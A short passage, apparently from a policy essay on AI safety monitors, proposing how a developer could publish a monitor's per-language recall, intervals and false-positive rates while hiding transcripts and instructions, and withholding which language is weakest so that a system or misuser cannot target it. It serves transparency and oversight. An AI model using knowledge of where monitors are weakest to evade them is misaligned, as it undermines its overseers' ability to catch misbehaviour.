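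A developer could publish that recall without revealing transcripts or the monitor's instructions, because the coverage table needs only the cell, the number of bad cases, the recall with its interval and the false-positive rate. If the developer is worried that the table would show a system, or a person misusing it, where the monitor is weakest, it could publish the worst cell's figure without naming the language and share the full table with outside auditors.
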